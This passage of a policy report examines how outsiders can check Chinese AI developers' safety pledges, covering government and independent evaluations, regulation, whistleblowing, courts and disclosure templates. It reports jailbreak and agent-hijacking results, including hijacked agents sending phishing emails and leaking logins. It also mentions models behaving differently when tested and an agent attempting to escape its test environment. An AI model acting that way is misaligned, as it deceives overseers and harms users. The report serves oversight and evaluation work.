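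There are several reasons to doubt that CAICT would be a rigorous examiner. Finding that most signatories did no serious red-teaming would embarrass CAICT, which spent two years promoting the pledge. It also needs companies to volunteer, and a company that expects a bad result can stay away. If CAICT published damning results by name, fewer companies might volunteer the following year. And because CAICT helped write the standard, it may not notice what the standard leaves out.

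On the other hand, testers have to know how to evaluate these models and be able to get companies to take part, and few Chinese organisations can do both. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, compared three Chinese safety evaluations and judged that CAICT's clearly stood out for its regular updates, partly because CAICT works with AIIA to bring companies in. Testers elsewhere also depend on companies' goodwill, but METR, for example, does not run the industry's association as CAICT does.

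CAICT has also reported results that an organisation interested only in promoting the industry would have withheld. Of the 15 models it tested in July 2025, it rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". The ratings are anonymous, but at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been rated medium or high risk, because only four of the 15 did better than medium. We can't tell whether any of DeepSeek's two models or Zhipu's four were rated medium or high risk, since all of either company's models could have been among those four.

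CAICT also found that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to coax it into misbehaving. CAICT did not name the model, so its users don't know to switch to another one. This anonymity does more harm than CAICT's conflicts of interest. If CAICT published names, methods and sample answers, other researchers could repeat the tests and check whether it had been too lenient with its members. Without that information, readers have to trust CAICT, which makes its conflicts of interest matter much more.

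The state's priorities may differ from a foreign reader's. Concordia AI reports that a state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority in late 2025 because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Both judgements may be reasonable, but a tester with those priorities would probably spend more time on hacking than on deception.

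### The state as a shareholder

The state can also influence a company by owning part of it. Graylin writes that central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups, and that companies planning to expand abroad often resist because foreign customers may distrust a state-owned supplier. He also describes DeepSeek as now partly state-owned, and says its valuation is based partly on the expectation that the state will support it. He doesn't name the shareholder or give the size of the stake, and his single account needs to be confirmed by a company register or filing.

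If he is right, it becomes harder to say whose rules DeepSeek is following. A state investor with a board seat could ask for test results and object to a launch, while one with 2% and no seat might learn little more than the public does. The investor would also have mixed interests, since a government that wants a national champion has a reason to rush the next model's release. To tell whose rules apply, an outsider would need to see the shareholder agreement and any record of the investor using its rights over a release.

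### Could regulation do the job instead?

The case for relying on the state is stronger than many foreign critics acknowledge. When a law binds every company, none can cite its competitors as a reason to weaken its commitments, as American developers did when they weakened their promises to pause. Chinese law also covers companies that haven't signed the pledges, such as Moonshot, and the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, which no industry association can do. Officials can revise their guidance every year and pressure companies between revisions. On this view, foreigners who can't see a company's test records can rely on the regulator's review, just as airline passengers rely on inspectors to read the maintenance logs.

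The comparison works only if the inspector checks for the right faults. For the risks in this report, the coverage is uneven:

| Risk | What Chinese rules do | What is left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot produces banned political content | Require tests and a filing before launch | Very little |
| A chatbot helps a trained person make a weapon | May catch blunt requests, but don't explicitly require tests of dangerous capabilities | Measuring the danger and deciding what to do about it |
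| Someone retrains downloaded weights to remove the refusals | Exempt open releases from the filing rules | Whether to test for this, and whether to release |
| An agent gets out of control | Tell developers to improve detection and recovery, with a mandatory standard still in draft | How much to spend, and when to stop |
| A model causes harm inside the company before launch | Don't require a filing until there is a public service | Almost everything |

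Regulation has largely replaced self-governance in the first row. If a company's only promise were to keep its chatbot within Chinese content rules, the filing lists would be decent evidence that it had done so. In the lower rows, the law leaves most decisions to the company, and a regulator's approval can't show how well the company made them. Officials may know more about all five rows than they publish, but the public has no equivalent of the accident reports that airline passengers can read.

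Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft one of the proposals for a national AI law, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". So for the most dangerous capabilities, the state relies on companies to govern themselves. A mandatory standard for agents would change part of this. Dated test records from before it takes effect would then be valuable, because they would show which companies tested before the law required it.

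## What outsiders can learn without the company's help

Anyone who can rent enough computing power can download DeepSeek's V4 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and test it without asking the company or the Chinese government for permission. Outsiders can't test closed American models such as Claude and GPT-5 as freely, because they have to send questions through the company's own service. Filters there may block some questions, the company may change the model overnight, and the terms of use may forbid certain tests. A tester who has downloaded the weights has a fixed copy, so they can repeat a test a year later. They can also retrain the model to see how easily its refusals can be removed.

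This makes it fairly easy to find out how a released Chinese model behaves, but much harder to find out what the company did before releasing it. Outsiders mostly have to learn that from people who know and are willing to talk, many of whom face greater legal risks in China than they would in the United States.

### Tests by the American government

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the updated R1, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly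 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses malicious instructions to try to divert an agent from the user's task. Agents running on the updated R1 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

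CAISI is not a neutral tester. The Trump administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI also measured price and how often models repeated Communist Party narratives, neither of which has much to do with a safety pledge. This is a good reason to be careful about the framing and the choice of tests, but a weaker reason to doubt the 94% figure, since DeepSeek could test its own model and publish a rebuttal.

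CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results, which makes it more credible. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on it. But it never refused in ten tasks where it had to build a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and nobody stated a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

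CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, agent security and safeguards, areas where Z.ai had reported no results. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, one in science and one in mathematics, to make sure that it had set the model up correctly. That counts as verification, but of claims about the model's ability rather than its safety.

The safeguard comparison with American models needs some care because CAISI ran Claude and GPT-5.5 as the public gets them, with the companies' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without filters. That setup is realistic for a business that downloads GLM-5.2, but Z.ai's own service may be safer. CAISI also did not test copies of GLM-5.2 modified to remove its refusals, which would presumably have been less safe.

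### Moonshot's Kimi models

A tester's priorities affect what the public learns. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it measured hacking, programming, science, mathematics and censorship. It found that the model went along with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. It reported no test of whether the model would refuse a harmful request.

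The July 2026 test of Kimi K3 was more relevant to safety. CAISI ran it with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, a week after the launch and before the planned release of the weights. One benchmark, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

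The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, badly protected systems. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

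Small differences in these scores mean little. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark in its own report earlier that month. The institutes also ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3.

The results could still serve as a baseline for judging Kimi's reported curbs on hacking if the institutes repeated the July tests on the current model.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

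Governments also want to know how soon openly available models will match the most dangerous closed ones. CAISI combines many benchmarks into one measure by treating models like pupils sitting an exam. A model with ability θ has a 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ. On the scale used in CAISI's charts, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half the tasks at some level (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points above it would solve about 91% (odds of 10 to 1).

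Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that, by this kind of measure, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models overall. The gap seems smaller for hacking alone. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that recent open models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The estimate is based on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks.

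DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times, which is a worrying finding about the model's safeguards. UK AISI also said that it had probably slightly underestimated the open models, since it didn't tune its setup to get the most out of them.

UK AISI needs American companies' cooperation to test closed models before release, which could make it gentler with them than with DeepSeek. But its account of open models is reasonably balanced, acknowledging their benefits, including for its own safety research.

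### Chinese and academic testers

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which began in 2025, covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 on 19 July, and in August it reported, as its main finding, that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

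This is a striking result from a Beijing organisation that depends on good relations with Chinese companies and officials. But a risk index can rise because models have become more capable, their safeguards have weakened or the tests have changed. A reader would have to separate these causes before blaming any particular company.

In February 2026, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a new round of risk tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The models tested include ones from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu and Tencent. In the first round, in July 2025, no model crossed any of the laboratory's red lines. The laboratory also builds models, so it has some interest in finding that current models are manageable. Still, it names the models it tests, which CAICT mostly doesn't do when it publishes results for companies that register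 for its assessments.

Academic benchmarks are useful because universities have less at stake in the rivalry between the two countries. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives these scores, where 1 is the best possible:

| Model | Average | System and operational risks | Content safety risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Anthropic Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
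| Alibaba Qwen3 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Meta Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| xAI Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Alibaba did better than Google and Meta, and the worst model was American. The models are now about a year old or more, but the scores are a reason not to treat "Chinese models" as a single group.

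### Why good behaviour doesn't prove good practice

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but the refusals alone don't show whether Z.ai tested the model for safety. Z.ai may have red-teamed the model, found that it helped hackers, and retrained it until it stopped. Or, without anyone at Z.ai running a test, the model may have learned to refuse from its training data, which could have included thousands of refusals written by other companies' chatbots.

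GLM-5.2's failures are as ambiguous as DeepSeek's poor benchmark scores. Z.ai may never have checked whether the model would build exploits, or may have found that it would and released it anyway, perhaps because security researchers need such a tool.

Patterns across several versions are better evidence than results from one. If outsiders published a weakness and the next three Z.ai models no longer had it, someone at the company was probably reading the results and acting on them. But the International AI Safety Report (2026) points out that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so a weakness that disappears in tests may remain in real use.

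Testing a released model doesn't reveal what unreleased models a company has or how its staff use them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had built two successors to Claude Mythos 5 and was using the stronger one heavily inside the company, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Outsiders knew this only because Anthropic told them. ByteDance or DeepSeek could also be using unreleased models heavily without outsiders knowing. Tests also can't show how well a company protects its weights from theft, who approved a launch, or what those people knew.

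Even access to released models may shrink. CNAS describes China's draft export controls as a possible shift away from the country's support for open weights. If Chinese companies kept their best models closed, foreign testers would have to test them through the companies' services and accept the companies' terms, as they already do with OpenAI.

CNAS (2026) has also called for faster testing, recommending that the American government publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. This would help companies decide whether to use a model, but three days is very little time for careful work, and anyone could have downloaded the weights by then.

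### Employees who speak up

An employee can describe what happened before a launch, which no benchmark can reveal. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported, citing people inside OpenAI, that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

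American companies have tried to keep employees quiet too. Two months earlier, Vox had reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law (SB 53) has protected employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to their managers or the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protections don't cover other employees or disclosures to newspapers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats California's choices in implementing the law as important for AI governance well beyond the state.

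China has no close equivalent for AI workers. In 2019, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidance calling for large rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. This could help an engineer who told a regulator that her company had faked its filing. It would help her less if the company had skipped a test it had only promised to run, since that may not be illegal.

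Going public is much riskier. Under China's Criminal Law, seriously infringing trade secrets is punishable by up to three years in prison, or up to ten in the worst cases. A separate offence, added in 2020, covers illegally giving trade secrets to foreign organisations or individuals and carries up to five years, or more if the circumstances are serious. Unpublished red-teaming results could well qualify as trade secrets, because they are confidential and valuable to competitors.

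Huawei employees have a particular reason to be cautious. Li Hongyuan, who had reported suspected fraud inside the company, spent 251 days in detention after Huawei accused him of extortion over his severance pay. Prosecutors released him in 2019 for lack of evidence. Huawei said it had a right and duty to report suspected crimes, and that Li could sue if he felt wronged.

### The Pangu letter

Despite these risks, someone who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models published a long anonymous letter on the code-sharing website GitHub in July 2025. Huawei had just released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE. An unidentified group called HonestAGI compared them with the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B and reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the parameters. The group took this as a sign that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's rather than training it from scratch.

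On 5 July, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had based Pangu Pro MoE on further training of another company's model, and said it had followed the licences for the open-source code it used. Its defenders argued that HonestAGI's method also gave high scores to other pairs of models that nobody had accused of copying.

The anonymous letter appeared the next day. Its author alleged that one team in the lab had repackaged Qwen models as Pangu and trained them further to hide their origin, but said other colleagues had trained their own models honestly. The author named managers and described internal teams as proof of working there.

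The letter is more detailed than a typical rumour, and part of it fits HonestAGI's claim. But the author may have read that claim before writing, so it isn't independent confirmation. Knowing how a lab is organised also doesn't show that someone saw any copying. Huawei's denial came before the letter, so it didn't address the new allegations about other models and a cover-up. Nobody has publicly established who wrote the letter or whether Huawei copied Alibaba's weights.

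The dispute was about where a model came from, not how Huawei tested it. But if the allegation is true, it also matters for safety, because a company that continues training someone else's model may inherit its refusals along with its abilities. Huawei's training records could settle the question, but only Huawei has them. Outsiders could make the first accusation because the weights were open, but they couldn't check the letter's claims about internal work without help from inside the company.

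### Journalists

Journalists can sometimes get documents that no employee would publish under their own name. In August 2025, Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed those passages. The document was unusually good evidence of the company's practice because it contained the working rules.

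Chinese journalists can do this kind of work, but within narrower limits. In 2020, the magazine *Renwu* (人物) showed how delivery platforms' algorithms kept shortening deadlines, which pushed riders to speed and run red lights. Ele.me and Meituan both promised changes soon afterwards. In *Media Politics in China* (2017), Maria Repnikova describes critical journalists and officials as improvising within limits that the party sets and often leaves vague. Reporting on riders' accidents fell within those limits, but a story that a national champion had released a model it knew could help terrorists might fall outside them.

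China bars private capital from news gathering and lets Chinese citizens work for foreign news organisations only as assistants, not as accredited reporters. A foreign reporter who wants to talk to a DeepSeek engineer often has to rely on a Chinese colleague with less legal protection. A lack of news stories from inside Chinese AI companies is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to report.

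### Courts

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over its records. In the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The case lets the parents' lawyers seek test schedules and internal messages that no journalist could demand.

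Chinese courts examine AI companies' conduct. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose service generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It found that the company had broken the rules by failing to provide a proper complaints channel, warn users of the risks or label its images. A court could find these failures by looking at the website. But Chinese claimants have no broad right to search the other side's files, so a family in the Raines' position would struggle to get a test schedule.

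Judgments can also be hard to find. In *Mass Digitization of Chinese Court Decisions* (2020), Benjamin Liebman and colleagues studied more than a million court documents from Henan province and found large differences in how much each court had put online. Foreign courts may not be able to get company records either, because Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. If an American judge ordered a Chinese developer to produce its safety records, the company could reply that obeying would be illegal in China.

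### Investors

Investors have a financial reason to check whether a company is telling the truth. In 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the investment firm Delphia for claiming to use clients' data in its AI when it did not. Investors have also exposed Chinese companies. In January 2020, the short seller Muddy Waters, which profits when share prices fall, circulated an anonymous report on Luckin Coffee. The report's researchers had recorded more than 11,000 hours of video in Luckin's shops and collected over 25,000 receipts. In April, Luckin admitted that staff had invented sales.

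Safety testing leaves much less for an investigator to count. Watching MiniMax's office, for example, wouldn't reveal how many hours its staff spent red-teaming. An investigator would need documents or interviews, and seeking them can be dangerous. In 2013, a Chinese court sentenced Kun Huang, a Canadian who had researched a mining company for a short seller, to two years in prison for damaging the company's reputation.

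The risks have grown since then. In 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five employees. They also raided Capvision, a consultancy that arranges interviews with industry experts. A revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect that July and broadened the definition of espionage to cover documents and data "related to national security and interests", without defining that phrase. Test results showing that a model can hack into power stations might well count, even if the researcher was only checking whether the developer was careful.

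### Competitors and the accusations against three Chinese companies

Competitors have the skill to find weaknesses in a company's models and a reason to publish them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed, and Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often too willing to help with misuse. Those tests depended on both companies' agreement, but Chinese developers could run similar tests on one another's open-weight models without it, though the Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids false or misleading claims that damage a competitor's reputation.

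Competitors may also notice misuse of their own systems. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they had trained their own models on the answers, a method known as distillation. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

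Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek. It said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and information from other companies. It also said it had caught MiniMax before the model in question came out. If so, a competitor saw part of a Chinese company's development work that no test of released models could have shown.

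The three companies did not immediately reply to reporters. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, pointed out that Anthropic had itself paid heavily over its training data. In 2025 it agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. His complaint about consistency is fair, but it has no bearing on who ran the accounts.

Anthropic had commercial and political reasons to make the accusation, since it competes with all three companies and used the case to argue for American export controls. It published totals and descriptions but not the account records, so outsiders could not check its attributions. Nobody has publicly established whether senior managers at the three companies approved the accounts, or how much the answers improved any model.

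Even if Anthropic's allegation is entirely true, using fake accounts would be dishonest but would not break the AI Safety Commitments, which don't mention copying and which Moonshot never signed. The allegation matters more for interpreting safety tests. Anthropic argued that copied models were unlikely to keep its safeguards. But if a company didn't filter out Claude's refusals before training, its model might learn to refuse dangerous requests without the company doing any safety work of its own.

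After Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, American officials made a similar accusation, saying that Moonshot had illegally trained it on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from any other model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to have much effect on K3. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain K3's weak hacking results.

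K3's test scores can't settle this, because a model might be weak at hacking for many other reasons. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* reports that the United States is threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms and that Beijing has vowed to retaliate. That gives both governments a reason to make claims about the dispute before they have good evidence. Moonshot's training records would be much better evidence than either side's statements, but a company facing sanctions has little reason to hand them to its accusers.

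## What companies would need to publish

Most of what outsiders need to judge a safety pledge is less sensitive than training records, which Moonshot may never release. This material consists of seven kinds of record, each with a name, date or number that could turn out to be wrong. In the table, "Chinese pledge" means the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024. The last column applies only to companies that have made the promise.

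| Promise | Least evidence that would make it checkable | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is in charge of safety (Chinese pledge) | The person's name, whom they report to, whether they can stop a release, and who can overrule them | The post stays empty, or a model goes out against the veto of a lead whom nobody had the power to overrule |
| Severe risks have limits (Seoul Commitments) | A dated safety framework with the dangers, the test for each, the result that counts as too high, and what happens then | The company releases a model whose risk is still above the limit |
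| Specialists test each model before release or update (Chinese pledge) | A full list of releases, and a system card for each with test methods, dates, results and the release decision | The card shows that testing began after the launch, or the company admits there was no test |
| Open releases get suitable precautions (Chinese pledge) | Test results for copies with the refusals trained out, and the conditions for each stage of release | The weights go out before the company has met its own conditions |
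| The company responds to incidents and learns from them (Chinese pledge, for infrastructure) | A log with dates, harm, cause and repair, and a rule for what goes in it | A serious incident that fits the rule is missing after the deadline |
| Staff can report dangers safely (neither pledge) | The whistleblowing policy, whom it covers, and a channel that bypasses the employee's managers | The company punishes someone for a report that the policy protects |
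| The company explains changes to its promises (Seoul Commitments) | Every old version, with dates and reasons for each change | A limit moves or disappears without a public explanation |

Neither pledge mentions whistleblowing, and only signatories of the Seoul Commitments have promised thresholds, so a missing document in those rows is often not a breach.

A written veto proves little by itself, so the company should also report each year how many releases the safety lead has delayed or changed. Several years of zeros, together with bad results in outside tests, would be hard to reconcile with a working veto.

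Companies could start the incident log with the fields suggested in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of China's annual internet summit. The fields cover what happened, which systems were involved, and the type and severity of the harm. The report also proposes sharing near misses, such as an agent that tries to break out of its test environment and fails. People from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax, Baidu and CAICT contributed to the report, although it does not represent their employers' views.

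An incident log needs a rule for which incidents to include, as well as fields to fill in for each one. Without that rule, a company that recorded every successful jailbreak would look far more dangerous than one that recorded only deaths.

A whistleblowing policy should specify whether it covers contractors and former staff, and whether the company's confidentiality agreements allow reports to a regulator. A Chinese company can promise not to file a complaint against an employee who makes a report, though it can't promise that prosecutors won't pursue the employee.

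### One release, filled in

Suppose an imaginary company, Lantern, releases an open-weight model called Lantern 4. Its website says that "the model underwent red-teaming", which tells a reader almost nothing. An entry that an outsider could check might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Lantern 4, the exact weights file posted on 25 May, with its hash |
| Danger | Help with breaking into computer networks |
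| Limits, set on 3 March | Usable help with at most 5% of malicious requests. With refusals trained out, at most 12 of 40 expert hacking tasks solved |
| Method | 200 requests, ten attempts at each, no outside filters. Two security engineers judge the answers by a published marking guide |
| First test, 2–13 April | Usable help with 46 requests (23%) |
| Repair, 14–28 April | More training to refuse such requests |
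| Retest, 29 April–6 May | Usable help with 8 of 200 new requests (4%). The copy without refusals solves 11 of 40 tasks |
| Decision, 8 May | Lin Yue, head of safety, approves the release. The launch moves from 27 April to 25 May |
| Gaps | Chinese and English only. One tester objects that 11 tasks is too close to the limit |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes if anyone alters the file. A reader can use it to check whether the model they downloaded is the one in the entry, and therefore whether the company released the version it tested.

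The number of attempts matters because attackers don't give up after one refusal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers given ten tries could get past models' safeguards about half the time. Lantern's 4% would have been much less reassuring if it had tried each request only once.

The entry is useful partly because it makes specific claims that critics can test or dispute. An outside tester could write 200 similar requests, make ten attempts at each and compare the results. If the model gave usable help with 60 of the requests, Lantern would need to explain why it found only 8 failures. A reader could also object to the sample size without running any tests. With 8 failures in 200 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, so Lantern hasn't shown that its model is under the 5% limit.

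The dates are harder to check. Lantern could have written the limits in May, after seeing the results, and backdated the document to March. To rule this out, it could post the document's hash in March on a site it doesn't control, then publish the document itself with the model. Anyone could then confirm that the text hadn't changed since March. There is no similarly simple way to verify the April test or Lin Yue's decision, so outsiders would still have to take those on trust.

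### The Chinese template

Chinese developers already have a format they can use. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 as an example for others to adopt, and they released version 2.0 in July 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains how the first version works. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight before the developer goes further. Crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on development or release. One red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents, and the framework names public benchmarks for testing a model's knowledge in this area.

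In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a companion document for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green models in full, should restrict or stage the release of yellow models, and should hold back red models.

The companion covers testing well. Because ordinary tests show only the minimum that an attacker could get out of a model, it also calls for retraining tests like those Zhipu reported in 2025, and for tests of copies with edited weights. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They also point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and post the result for people who couldn't do it themselves.

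The document also helps clarify the Chinese pledge to test every "update", which leaves that word undefined. A developer should repeat the affected tests after any material change in the training data, the later stages of training, the architecture, the model's tools and agent abilities, or how the company releases it. For models that reason at length before answering, the developer should state in the card whether monitoring covers the reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains.

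Its thresholds are much less useful to outsiders. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement that weighs the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how much harm society could absorb. The same model could be above the threshold one year and below it the next. It would be very hard to prove that a company had crossed such a line, though the approach may be sensible risk management. The main framework has more specific red lines for each danger, and a company that adopted them would be easier to hold accountable.

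Neither document is binding. Three people from Z.ai contributed to the companion, but it contains no commitment by Z.ai to apply it, so it doesn't replace the framework that the company owes under the Seoul Commitments. Still, Z.ai helped write a list of the tests that a responsible open release needs, so it can't easily claim not to know what to publish.

Adopting the documents in full might be inconvenient. When Liu and colleagues tested models against the first version in July 2025, most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. A developer that applied the companion's release rule to those results would have to restrict or stage many ordinary releases, or argue that the yellow threshold was set at the wrong level.

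### California and Europe

California's SB 53 comes closest to the list above. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering their thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, and makes it illegal for them not to follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role outside evaluators played.

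SB 53 leaves gaps too. It doesn't require a company to name its safety lead or to give a full dated test record like Lantern's. Companies report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but the public gets only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for more detail, but most of it goes to officials. A company that signs the safety and security chapter gives the European Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which help readers interpret the scores. The company has to publish summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. It also reports serious incidents to the AI Office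 within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Both regimes can apply to Chinese companies, though perhaps to few of their models so far. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are well above that threshold, while Zhipu and MiniMax were far below it when they listed in Hong Kong.

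The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding on anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Companies must test such models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, even if they release them under an open licence.

Outsiders can roughly estimate a model's training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters it uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and by the number of tokens in its training data. They can do this only if the developer publishes both numbers. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Later Chinese models are bigger, so some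 may have crossed the European threshold.

No Chinese company was on the list of signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025. Meta had refused to sign, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign the Code still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### Would publishing reveal too much?

The test methods, results and decisions on the list would not let a rival copy the model, although trade secrets are the most familiar objection to publishing them. Some entries could reveal more, such as how a company filters dangerous material out of its training data, and a summary of those would be enough. Launch plans are sensitive before a launch but rarely afterwards, so companies could wait until then to publish them.

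Redaction needs rules, or a company could black out every bad result. SB 53 sets a good example by letting a developer remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but requiring it to keep the full version for five years. The developer must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, so readers know that a result exists and don't have to wonder whether anyone ran the test.

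Some details of security work should stay private. A description of how ByteDance protects its weights, for example, would mostly help someone trying to steal them. In the public version, companies could list the kinds of attack they tested against and the dates of the tests, but redact the findings.

Jailbreaks that still work and test questions about weapons could directly help attackers. The company can redact these and still publish the number of questions, an outline of the marking guide and the score. If a test reveals a flaw in someone else's software, the company should delay publication until the flaw is fixed.

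Criminals could use even a bare score on hacking tasks to choose a capable model. But developers already advertise such scores when they are good, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Once a model's weights are public, criminals can also test it themselves, so hiding its weak safeguards would mostly keep customers from learning about them.

### Sanctions and Chinese law

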